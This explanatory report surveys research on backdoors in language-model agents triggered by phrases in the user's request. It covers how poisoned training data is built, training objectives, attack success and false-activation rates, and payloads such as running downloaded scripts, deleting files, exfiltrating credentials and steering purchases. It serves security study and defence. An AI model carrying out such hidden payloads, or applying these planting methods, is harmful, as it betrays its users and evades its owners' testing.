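# Backdoors triggered by phrases in the user's request to a language-model agent

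## What is a backdoor triggered by the user's request?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a particular trigger is present. The model behaves normally otherwise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of an image classifier in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. An attacker poisons the training so that adding a square of white pixels to a picture makes the classifier give it the label the attacker wants. In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole topic.

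Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents, which act through software tools instead of only writing replies. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained agents to download and run hostile code when an instruction ended with two extra words. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained a shopping agent to search only for Adidas products whenever a customer asked for sneakers. In both cases the trigger was in the request, which is the task instruction the user gives the agent. The harmful action that follows is called the payload.

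### From a request to an action

An agent works in a loop. The user gives it a request. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action, software carries the action out, and the result comes back to the model as text, which researchers call an observation. The model then picks its next action with that observation in view, and so on until it gives a final answer. Yang and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

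$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that the environment $O$ returns. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible thought and action given the request and all earlier steps.

The agent's action at every step depends on the request $q$, so a trigger in the request can take effect on the first step or much later. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user tells an agent to delete one file. The agent lists the directory and moves into it as usual, and only then deletes everything there.

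The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, lists the available tools and executes the model's choices. In current systems, the model makes those choices through tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a tool and fill in its arguments. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, explains that a malicious tool call is as well formed as a benign one, so the harness runs it in the same way and with the harness's privileges, which are often the user's.

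A backdoor can do harm more directly in an agent than in a chatbot. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, however, the backdoored model agrees with the user, so someone who asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito is told Quito. That false answer has no further effect unless a person believes it. An agent's output can have an effect without anyone believing it, because the harness runs the agent's commands. Wang and colleagues call these content-level and action-level attacks, and add that an agent's output may look harmless until a tool acts on it.

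The harness limits the harm a backdoor can cause. An agent without permission to write files cannot delete protected data by itself, whatever its weights contain.

### The rule as a formula

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a conditional policy. For triggers in the request it comes down to this:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid q, s) & \text{if } T(q) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid q, s) & \text{if } T(q) = 0 \end{cases}$$

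The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, given the request $q$ and everything else in its situation, $s$. $T$ is the trigger predicate: it equals 1 if the request contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. When $T$ is 1 the agent follows the malicious policy, and when $T$ is 0 it follows the normal one. (Matsuoka's full version also lets $T$ depend on retrieved documents, stored memory and the state of the harness.)

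$T$ can test for a topic or a set of words instead of an exact string. The shopping agent's trigger is the topic of sneakers. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) use sets of one to five ordinary words from a professional field, and the backdoor is meant to fire when all the words in a set appear anywhere in the query.

The formula is an idealisation, because a neural network has no line of code that checks for the trigger. Training pushes the model towards the two-part behaviour, and how closely it gets there has to be tested. The lower branch matters to the attacker as much as the upper one, since a model that misbehaves on ordinary requests will not stay in use for long. Syros and colleagues explicitly require the backdoored model to behave approximately as the original did on input without the trigger. If it does, an owner who tests only ordinary requests will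 find little sign of the backdoor.

Triggers can also appear in what the agent observes, such as a web page or a file name. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) includes triggers in both the user's request and the agent's observations in its definition. Syros and colleagues put their triggers in tool results, whereas this report covers backdoors triggered by the user's request.

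### Two extra words and a correct answer

BadAgent illustrates the rule with an agent that runs a Linux computer by issuing commands. A user asks how many files are in the directory /etc, where Linux keeps its configuration files. Normally the agent lists the directory, gets output too long to display in full, counts the entries with a second command and answers 220.

In the triggered version, the words "you know" follow the question, and the agent's first action is to fetch code from an untrusted source and run it. The observation it gets back is a message that the server has been attacked. The agent still goes on to list the directory, count the entries and answer 220.

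This exchange is a poisoned example from the training data. It pairs the trigger with the payload, which is the behaviour Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn. They print another example in which the same common two-word phrase follows a different task, finding files in the home directory that belong to the administrator account and that other users can read. Again the agent runs the hostile script first and then gives a correct list. The payload is unrelated to either task and depends only on the phrase.

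A user who checks only the final number will find it correct and miss the evidence, which is in the commands run partway through the task and, in this example, in the model's written reasoning, which explicitly mentions the trigger. Syros and colleagues call this kind of payload interleaving because it runs alongside the task without changing the task's outcome. They call a payload truncating if it instead ends the task, for example by wiping the working files.

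The /etc example also fits awkwardly into the best-known classification. Yang and colleagues use the name Query-Attack for a backdoor whose trigger is in the request, but they define it within a class of attacks that change the agent's final output. They put attacks that leave the final output correct in a separate class. The /etc example shares features with both classes because its trigger is in the request and its final output is correct. The trigger's location determines who enters it, so Query-Attack is a convenient name here for any backdoor whose trigger is in the request.

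### Why the trigger is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are well-known ways to make a language model misbehave without changing its training. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's main user tries to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Prompt injection works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream. The user can supply the untrusted text (direct injection), or a third party can plant it in a document or web page that the model will read (indirect injection). In the version aimed at agents, which NIST calls "agent hijacking", an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent may take in.

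A prompt injection of this sort contains instructions for the model. A jailbreak is meant to get around the model's restrictions, and it accompanies a request for the forbidden thing. The phrase "You know" neither gives an instruction nor targets a restriction. Nobody could infer from those two words that a download should follow, and a model without the backdoor doesn't associate them with a download.

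Experiments support this. Wang and colleagues gave requests containing the trigger to three models they had not attacked, and the payload appeared in 0% of cases. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the same control on models they had trained from scratch. One of their triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which occurs naturally in the user's request. The payload was a command that downloads a remote script and runs it. Their clean models never produced that command, with or without the trigger, and their poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

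A backdoor's harmful rule is in the model's weights, and the trigger only activates it. Prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged and, as Matsuoka puts it, supplies the malicious policy afresh at run time. Both can produce the same sequence of tool calls, so they are easy to confuse afterwards. In principle, running the same request through a clean copy of the model would help distinguish them, because an injected instruction may well work there too, while a backdoor trigger should have no effect.

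One borderline case is a backdoor that NIST describes, in which a planted phrase acts as a universal jailbreak, so the model stops refusing whenever the phrase is present. This is still a backdoor because the phrase works only on the poisoned model. The payload is the loss of refusals, and the rest of the request supplies the harmful instruction.

The literature does not always distinguish backdoors from indirect prompt injection. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes backdoor attacks on agents as "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". The control results above are evidence against treating the two as the same, because a trigger that has no effect on a clean model cannot be an instruction to it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists models with intentionally placed backdoors as one category of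 risk and puts adversarial data, such as indirect prompt injection, in another.

### Planting the backdoor and entering the trigger

The attack has two steps, which may be months apart. First, someone plants the backdoor during training, either by corrupting the data or by training a backdoored model and publishing it. Later, someone includes the trigger phrase in a request to the agent. The backdoor stays dormant until then, and the same phrase has no special effect on an agent without the backdoor.

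The person who plants a backdoor need not be the one who triggers it. Matsuoka imagines a company whose agents behave normally for months, until someone who may have had no part in planting the rule sends the words that activate it. This separation can also make the attack harder, because the attacker still needs the trigger to appear. Syros and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned model and then has no control over who downloads it or which harness they use.

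The supplier of the trigger is the person or program that puts it into the request. There are three possibilities:

- The attacker has access to the deployed agent and enters the trigger as one of its users. Wang and colleagues call this an active attack.
- An ordinary user, who knows nothing of the backdoor, happens to write the trigger while asking for something.
- A victim enters the trigger because the attacker has led them to do so.

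The weights, the trigger and the payload can be identical in all three.

### What the experiments count

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the agent carries out the payload. Syros and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(\tau(x); \theta^*) = \pi(y)]$$

where $f$ is the model with its backdoored weights $\theta^*$, $\tau(x)$ is an input $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $\pi(y)$ is the attacker's tool call. Replace $\tau(x)$ with plain $x$ and the same expression gives the rate of false activation, in which the payload fires on a request that does not contain the trigger. Syros and colleagues call this the false-trigger rate.

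Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers count successes differently. For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the payload appears at least once, reasoning that an attacker will get many chances and needs only one. Yang and colleagues measure the share of runs in which the agent's thoughts and actions show the planted behaviour. A 90% rate would be a much stronger result on the second measure.

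An innocent activation occurs when the payload fires because a user who knows nothing of the backdoor wrote the trigger. One of the triggers that Zhang and Pei list for medical assistants is the pair of words "caregiver" and "support". Their payload reads the user's stored personal details and sends them to an outside server. If a woman looking after her father asks such an assistant where to find caregiver support, and it sends off her details, that is an innocent activation. The backdoor has worked as its maker intended, and in an experiment this would count towards the attack success rate. If the assistant sent her details when her question contained only the word "caregiver", that would be a false activation, which is an error from the attacker's point of view too.

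The three quantities fit together. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary requests that happen to contain the trigger, and FA the rate of false activation. The payload then fires on a share of ordinary requests equal to

$$p \cdot \text{ASR} + (1 - p) \cdot \text{FA}$$

assuming that the success rate measured in tests carries over to the way people really write. The first term is innocent activation and the second is false activation. To take invented figures, if one request in a thousand contains the trigger, the success rate is 90% and false activations never occur, an agent that handles 100,000 ordinary requests a day will carry out the payload about 90 times, with no attacker at the keyboard. Experiments of the kind described here estimate ASR and FA. They cannot supply $p$, because the researchers decide how many of their test prompts contain the trigger.

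## How does training tie a phrase to a harmful action?

The attack success rate and the false activation rate both depend on what the model learned in training. An attacker can influence this by poisoning a developer's training data or by publishing a backdoored model, and the two routes have different requirements.

### Contributing data or publishing a model

Developers often fine-tune a general language model on recorded agent tasks. Each record, called a trajectory, contains a request and the actions and observations that followed. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) considers an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies trajectories, some of which contain a trigger and a malicious action. This attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or the training run. But the developer has to accept the data, and the attacker has to know which actions the harness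 will run, because badly formed actions would only teach the model to write commands that fail. The attacker also can't control how much clean data the developer adds.

Boisvert and colleagues also test an indirect version of the attack. Many developers collect trajectories by running a strong "teacher" agent on websites and tools. An attacker who controls a page the teacher visits can plant a prompt injection there, and if the teacher follows it, the trajectory containing the harmful behaviour goes into the training set. This puts the trigger in an observation. To put a trigger in the request as well, the attacker would have to influence the tasks that the developer gives the teacher, which control of a web page doesn't allow.

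Hu and colleagues poison the model earlier, during pretraining, when it learns from huge amounts of public web text. Their attacker only posts documents online and doesn't know the model's architecture, its later training or the format in which it will receive requests. They assume that the documents get into the training corpus and make up at most 0.1% of it. In their corpus of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), that limit is about 100 million tokens.

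An attacker who publishes a model has far more control. In Syros and colleagues' study, the attacker can choose the trigger, the payload, the training method and the proportion of poisoned examples. But the attacker also has to attract users. Zhang and Pei imagine one who advertises the model as an assistant for a particular profession, to attract people whose questions will naturally contain the trigger words. Wang and colleagues' design includes both victims who use the downloaded model as it is and those who fine-tune it again first.

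Planting a backdoor can damage a model's performance, and few people will adopt a model that performs badly. When Syros and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on poisoned coding tasks, its score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of computer-terminal tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. They then gave it twelve steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Its score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and the attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

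The repair worked less well on the 9-billion-parameter model. Its TerminalBench-Lite score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover. Much of the remaining gap came from runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, the repaired model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came within about a point of it on SWE-bench Verified, though users would still experience the extra timeouts.

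### How a clean trajectory becomes a poisoned example

Wang and colleagues started from AgentInstruct, a public collection of agent trajectories. To poison a trajectory, such as one for counting the files in /etc, they added the trigger to the end of the request. Right after the request, they inserted an agent turn containing the payload, followed by a plausible reply from the computer. They left the rest of the trajectory unchanged, including the correct answer.

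Fine-tuning on such an example makes the agent's recorded turns more probable, given everything before them. Syros and colleagues state that the loss (the error that training reduces) covers only the agent's own turns, as is standard in this kind of training, while the request and the tool results serve only as context. The model therefore learns what to do after reading the trigger but gets no practice in writing it. If many poisoned examples involve different tasks and share only the trigger and the payload, the trigger is the most useful clue for predicting the inserted turn, and training strengthens the connection between the two.

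Yang and colleagues generated new trajectories for their shopping examples instead of editing old ones. They had GPT-4 carry out sneaker-shopping tasks with an extra instruction to search for Adidas, and kept the runs that followed the instruction and met a quality threshold. They didn't need to insert a trigger, because every customer was already asking for sneakers. These trajectories are also more coherent than spliced ones, since the agent's thoughts and searches all serve the same goal.

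Payloads that use several tools need longer training examples. Zhang and Pei pair each query with some reasoning, a call that reads the user's stored details, a second call that sends them out, and finally a helpful answer. They varied the wording and purpose of the queries so that the model would not tie the payload to one way of asking.

### Stating the rule in prose

A poisoned example does not have to show an agent at work. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of pretraining document: imitation transcripts, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload, and ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and payload as a fact about some computer system.

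Training on prose worked much better than training on transcripts. When the trigger was a file path in the user's request, the researchers' largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the payload at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts after training on prose, compared with 3.2% after training on transcripts. The researchers suggest that a model learns a habit of responding from transcripts, and that later training on clean conversations can overwrite this habit. From prose, they suggest, it may learn something more like a belief, which the clean conversations never contradict. They did not test this explanation directly.

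Straight after pretraining, the payload seldom appeared because the model had not yet learned the chat format. It emerged once the developers' clean fine-tuning had taught the model to follow requests and use a terminal. This timing fits the explanation that the model learned the rule from the poisoned data and the ability to act on it from the clean data. The model had also learned something more general than a list of strings. Before any further training, paths absent from the poisoned data triggered the payload about as often (92.0%) as paths included in it (92.2%).

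The payload in these results is always the same short command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether prose could plant a payload that adapts to the computer it runs on.

### The training objective

For backdoors planted with trajectories, Yang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a probability to maximise. Suppose that a task takes $N$ steps and that the agent behaves normally for the first $j$ of them. A hat marks what differs from a normal run, so $\hat q$ is a request that contains the trigger and $\widehat{ta}_i$ is a thought and action that the attacker wants at step $i$. If $h_i$ stands for everything the agent has done and observed before step $i$, their objective for a Query-Attack is

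$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_q}\Bigg[\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid \hat q, h_i)}_{\text{normal steps}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_{j+1} \mid \hat q, h_{j+1})}_{\text{switch}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\prod_{i=j+2}^{N}\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid \hat q, \hat h_i)}_{\text{continuation}}\Bigg]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the poisoned examples $\hat D_q$.

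The "normal steps" factor is the probability that an agent that has read the trigger still takes the ordinary steps recorded in the example. If $j = 0$, there are no such steps, so the factor equals 1.

The "switch" factor is the probability of the first malicious step. The agent's history before that step is normal, so only the trigger in the request indicates that the agent should act differently.

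The "continuation" factor covers the remaining steps, for which the history $\hat h_i$ includes the malicious step and whatever the environment returned. If the attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task as though nothing had happened, training on this factor teaches the model to do so.

Standard fine-tuning maximises the average logarithm of these probabilities, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each step.

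### Acting at once or waiting

In the Adidas backdoor, $j = 0$, because the agent's first thought is to look for Adidas and its first search contains the brand name. In the file-deletion example, $j$ is greater than 0, because the agent runs two ordinary commands before the deletion, and someone who watched only those two would see nothing wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested Query-Attack only with $j = 0$. The deletion case illustrates the formula, and they give no success rate for it.

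Training a model to take a different first step on some tasks might also make it start other tasks badly. To test for this, one study compared an agent trained on 50 poisoned examples with a control trained on clean examples of the same 50 requests. On requests unrelated to sneakers, the backdoored agent scored lower on five of six measures. Most of the differences were small, and the clean models' scores also varied, so this is weak evidence that the backdoor worsens performance on other requests.

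Waiting has a cost of its own, because the agent has to get through the normal steps first. To take invented figures, suppose that the deletion backdoor has four steps: list the directory (probability 0.98), move into it (0.98), delete everything (0.90) and report that the job is done (0.98). The probability of the whole sequence is

$$0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.85$$

The probability that the model carries out the deletion is about 0.86, compared with 0.90 if the deletion came first. With ten normal steps before it, the probability would be $0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.74$, even though the model is just as likely to take the malicious step once it reaches it.

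Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But the product is the probability of one exact sequence of steps. An agent that lists the files with a different command can still delete them, so the measured attack success rate could be higher than the product.

Zhang and Pei use similar arithmetic for a conversation in which the attacker's server tries to extract more personal details at every turn. They assume here that turns are independent, so if each succeeds with probability $p$, then $t$ turns in a row succeed with probability $p^t$. Their backdoor fired on 97.0% of triggered queries, and the server's replies got past one set of filters 81.2% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.79 and the chance of five successes in a row is about 0.30. Every successful turn leaks some information, so the attacker does not need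 an unbroken run.

### Why the attacker also needs clean examples

The objective above covers only requests that contain the trigger, so a model could satisfy it perfectly by taking the malicious steps on every request. Attackers therefore train on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. The poisoned examples make the malicious steps more likely after the trigger, and the clean examples make normal behaviour more likely when the trigger is absent.

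It is less certain how many clean examples this takes. Wang and colleagues say they poisoned 50% of their training data, but their main results for one model, ChatGLM3-6B, are identical to the results they list elsewhere under a poisoning rate of 100%. If every example in that run was poisoned, clean examples would seem to be less important than the argument suggests, because the model still never carried out the payload on clean test cases. The conflicting labels make this evidence hard to rely on.

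The choice of clean examples matters as well as their number. The sneaker backdoor of Yang and colleagues misfired on at most 1% of 200 shopping requests that did not mention sneakers, and all of the misfires were on requests for shoes. The model had apparently learned a rule about things like sneakers. More clean examples of people buying other shoes might have narrowed that rule to sneakers alone.

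Clean examples in the training data can also weaken a backdoor. When the same researchers widened the trigger to include shirts, boots, shoes and other clothing, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 68% with the same number of poisoned examples. They attributed the drop to clean examples already in the data, in which customers asked for such goods and the agent bought other brands. An attacker who trains and publishes the model can remove those examples, unlike one who only contributes data.

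Syros and colleagues paired each poisoned trajectory with a clean copy that lacked the trigger and the payload, because they worried that the model would otherwise tie the payload to some incidental feature of the surrounding text. With this pairing, the false activation rate was zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model, payload and poisoning rate, and 5% in the other. They did not train a version without the clean copies, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of this was due to the pairing.

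In another experiment, the payload was meant to fire only if the trigger was present and the harness also offered a particular tool. The training data included clean examples with the trigger but not the tool, and others with the tool but not the trigger. When both were present, the payload fired in 62.8% of runs with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. Without the tool, it never fired in response to the trigger.

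When a trigger combines several ordinary words, the model also needs to learn not to take the harmful action when only some of them appear. Zhang and Pei mixed in matched clean samples, which they describe as containing no trigger terms. Such samples would not teach the model to ignore "caregiver" when "support" is absent. They measured false activation on general-purpose queries, which would seldom test this.

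### The role of written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they act, so an attacker has to decide what reasoning to put in a poisoned example. In November 2026 Syros and colleagues reported that this choice made a very large difference. They trained on about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks, 1,200 poisoned trajectories and the 1,200 clean copies. In the standard poisoned trajectories, the model's reasoning acknowledges the trigger before the payload and the payload itself afterwards. They then trained again without those acknowledgements, keeping the poisoning rate and payload the same.

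The models were tested on held-out tasks of the kind used in training and on five unfamiliar open-source code repositories. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model and test | With acknowledgement | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, familiar tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, unfamiliar repositories | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion parameters, familiar tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |
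| 9 billion parameters, unfamiliar repositories | 84.1% | 0.0% |

The backdoor nearly disappeared on unfamiliar repositories. The larger model still carried out the payload on most familiar tasks, so it had learned some connection between the phrase and the payload, but that connection depended on features of the training tasks. Anyone who tested the model only on familiar tasks would have concluded that the attack still worked fairly well.

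One plausible explanation is that the acknowledgement splits a hard step into two easier ones, detecting the trigger and acting on it. Once the model has written that the trigger is present, those words become part of the context for its next tool call. The two steps seem to be separable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of what later fine-tuning does to agent backdoors, found that a model can stop taking the harmful action while it still detects the trigger.

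Syros and colleagues describe their version without acknowledgements as an adaptation of Wang and colleagues' method, and conclude that the older method fails on modern reasoning models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agent's written thought does mention the trigger in the poisoned example that Wang and colleagues print.

The triggers in this experiment came in tool results, such as file names and file contents, so applying the finding to triggers in the user's request is an inference. Request triggers may depend less on acknowledgement. With 50 poisoned examples, Yang and colleagues reached a 100% success rate for a trigger in the request and 78% for one in an observation, which suggests that models learn request triggers more easily. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by the request using prose documents that showed no agent's reasoning, although they did so in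 pretraining and counted a single success in 32 tries. A direct test would remove the acknowledgement from otherwise identical trajectories with the trigger in the request, and none of these experiments did that.

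## How often do these backdoors fire in experiments, and have any been found in use?

In published tests that put the trigger in the user's request, a backdoor trained on enough poisoned examples usually fired more than 80% of the time. But most of these tests were small and used requests much like those in the training data. It is harder to tell whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack.

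### BadAgent's operating-system task

Wang and colleagues backdoored three models, ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, whose names give their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. They fine-tuned each one by two methods, AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which reduce the computing resources needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. AdaLoRA adjusts during training how many added weights each part of the model gets, while QLoRA saves memory by keeping the original model in compressed form.

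The paper's main result is a success rate of at least 85% on three tasks: operating a Linux computer, navigating websites and shopping online. Only the Linux task put the trigger in the user's request. In the other two, the agent encountered the trigger in its observations, as an invisible button on a web page or a product on sale in the shop. Twelve of the eighteen success rates in the main results therefore don't measure backdoors triggered by the request.

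When the models were fine-tuned with AdaLoRA, the backdoor fired in 85% of operating-system tests for ChatGLM3-6B and AgentLM-7B and in 90% for AgentLM-13B. With QLoRA, the rates were 100% for ChatGLM3-6B and AgentLM-7B and 95% for AgentLM-13B. None of the six backdoored models carried out the payload when the request lacked the trigger.

These rates seem to rest on about 20 test cases, because each model's success rate on this task is a multiple of 5 percentage points. The shopping results support this inference. They move in steps of one thirty-sixth (94.4%, 97.2%, 100%), which suggests about 36 test cases. Yang and colleagues count about 350 shopping examples in the same dataset, and Wang and colleagues set aside a tenth of these for testing. Wang and colleagues describe their figures as means of five runs, but averaging five different runs would normally produce finer steps, so either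 the runs agreed exactly or the tables contain results from a single run.

A rate of 85% on 20 test cases means 17 successes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The results for AdaLoRA and QLoRA on ChatGLM3-6B differ by only three test cases.

The absence of false activations is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason. Suppose that a backdoored model misfires on 5% of ordinary requests. The probability of seeing no misfires in 20 tests is

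$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so a test of this size would miss the problem about a third of the time. An agent with that misfire rate and 100,000 ordinary requests a day would carry out the payload about 5,000 times a day, and its owner would probably notice. All six models had a clean record, which makes a rate as high as 5% less likely, but they apparently faced the same 20 or so requests.

### How much poisoned data BadAgent needed

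Wang and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples in ChatGLM3-6B's training data. With AdaLoRA, the backdoor's success rate on the operating-system task was 85% when all the data was poisoned, 70% when 60% was, and 35% when 20% was. With QLoRA, it was 100% at all three levels. An attacker who can only contribute data doesn't choose the fine-tuning method, so on this evidence the same poisoned data could produce a backdoor that works reliably or one that usually fails.

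The claim of at least 85% success at the stated poisoning ratio is also probably false for ChatGLM3-6B with AdaLoRA. The model's main results are labelled both 50% and 100% poisoned, and the trend in these results suggests that 100% is correct. If AdaLoRA reached only 70% success with 60% of the data poisoned, it is unlikely to have reached 85% with 50% poisoned.

The QLoRA results are better supported. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used half of the original data as the backdoor training set, and QLoRA produced success rates of 95% or 100% on the operating-system task for all three models.

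Their other measure, the follow step ratio, is meant to show how well the agent performs the rest of the task, but it is hard to interpret. Models without the backdoor scored 67% to 71% on ordinary operating-system requests but 0% on requests containing the trigger, although two extra words should hardly stop a normal agent from counting files. This may be because the measure compares each run with the poisoned trajectory and gives no credit after the first mismatch. A clean model never takes the malicious first step, so it would score zero however well it did the task. If so, the ratio can't be used to measure how much the payload disrupts the user's work.

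### From five poisoned examples to fifty

Yang and colleagues show more clearly how success grows with the number of poisoned examples. They trained Llama 2 7B on a mix of agent tasks that included the roughly 350 shopping examples, and added 5 to 50 poisoned ones. For the Query-Attack, they tested each model on 100 requests for sneakers. They ran a parallel experiment with the trigger in an observation.

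| Poisoned examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, trigger in the request | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, trigger in an observation | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

Five poisoned examples, 1.4% of the shopping data and 0.3% of all the training data, were enough to make the backdoor fire on more than a third of the sneaker requests. Models trained without poisoned examples never showed the behaviour.

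Yang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 83% with 30 poisoned examples, while BadAgent with AdaLoRA reached only 35% with a similar number. That number is an estimate. If Wang and colleagues had 20 operating-system test cases, they had about 160 training examples for that task, and a poisoning ratio of 20% would be about 32 of them. The payload may account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues' backdoor added "Adidas" to a search the agent was about to make anyway, while BadAgent's made the agent download a malicious script when its task was to count files. The studies also used different models and training set-ups, so the causes can't be separated.

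The comparison between the two rows of the table is also not perfectly controlled. In the observation version, the agent searches as usual and must then buy Adidas shoes if any appear in the results. Models without a backdoor did this in 7% to 9% of tests. Yang and colleagues also had to restrict the observation tests to requests whose normal search results included Adidas products.

BadAgent's AdaLoRA results go against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents learn triggers in the request more easily. At the 20% poisoning ratio, the attack success rate was 35% for the operating-system task, where the trigger was in the request, but 86% for shopping and 91% for web navigation, where it was in an observation. These results show that a trigger in the request is not always easier to plant, but they don't refute the conclusion, because the task and payload changed along with the trigger's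 location.

### Why the shoppers got worse shoes

The sneaker backdoor made purchases match customers' requests less well. WebShop, the simulated shop in these tests, gives each purchase a reward based on how well it matches the request. On sneaker requests, the model trained on 50 poisoned examples had an average reward of 48.3, compared with 61.8 for the clean control. On other shopping requests, the two models scored nearly the same, at 60.8 and 61.7 respectively.

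Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. The Adidas range may have nothing in the colour or size the customer wants, in which case the agent can go back and forth between products until it runs out of turns. Even when it buys a shoe, the best Adidas option may be a worse match than the best shoe in the whole shop.

The second reason probably matters more at 50 poisoned examples. That model completed 94% of the sneaker tasks, against 84% for the control, so it is unlikely to have run out of turns often. The rewards also vary erratically from one setting to the next. The model with 10 poisoned examples earned 64.2, more than the control, even though its backdoor fired half the time. A shop owner who tracked customer satisfaction might therefore see it drop for sneaker purchases, but not reliably.

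### Newer models with the trigger in the request

Both studies used models from 2023. Their agents wrote actions as text for agent-specific software to interpret. Current models instead make tool calls and often reason at length first, so the studies' success rates may not apply to them.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, tested six newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Hammer2.1 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their backdoors stay dormant until someone quantizes the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. People who run models on their own computers do this routinely.

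All three of their main attacks put the trigger in the user's message. In the first, a fixed phrase makes the model call a particular diagnostic tool. In the second, the phrase includes an identifier, which the model copies into an otherwise correct tool call. In the third, a customer who mentions Expedia or United gets a recommendation for that company. The results below are ranges across the six models.

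| Attack | Full precision | After quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the attacker's chosen tool | 0% | 82–100% |
| Copies the identifier into a tool call | 0% | 87–100% |
| Recommends the named company | 0% | 76–100% |

Liu and Yan tried three quantization formats and report the highest success rate for each combination of model and attack, so a user who chose another format might see a lower rate. The false activation rate was zero for the first attack in every model and format but reached 13% for the second, which would make that backdoor easy to notice in use.

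The zeros in the table mean that someone could test the published model with the exact trigger phrase, see nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by quantizing the model. A success rate therefore applies only to the version tested.

The studies also define success differently. For the tool-choice attack, Liu and Yan checked whether the right tool name appeared in the model's output. Syros and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harness ran the payload and the payload had its intended effect. In one of their experiments, the model produced the malicious call in 41.3% of tests, but the attack worked in only 32.7% because some of the calls contained mistakes. Liu and Yan's rates might fall somewhat under the stricter definition.

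Results from other newer models are similar. According to Matsuoka's summary, Zhang and Pei's triggers, which are sets of words in the user's request, fired more than 94% of the time in three model families.

### Two demonstrations from industry

Security companies have also built backdoors of this kind, though they have released less detail about their tests. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a demonstration by the company Chaos Labs. The trigger was an ordinary office request, "summarize today's meetings". When the agent received it, it collected passwords, other credentials and a transcript of the session, and sent them to an outside address. The team used Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, and connected it to an unmodified version of Pi, an open-source coding harness.

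Goldberg doesn't report a success rate or the number of trials. The demonstration includes two ordinary requests, for the capital of France and the location of Apple's headquarters. The model answers both correctly, but neither resembles the trigger. A request to summarise yesterday's meetings or today's emails would have been a more useful control, because a model that small might well have learned to steal credentials whenever someone asks for a summary.

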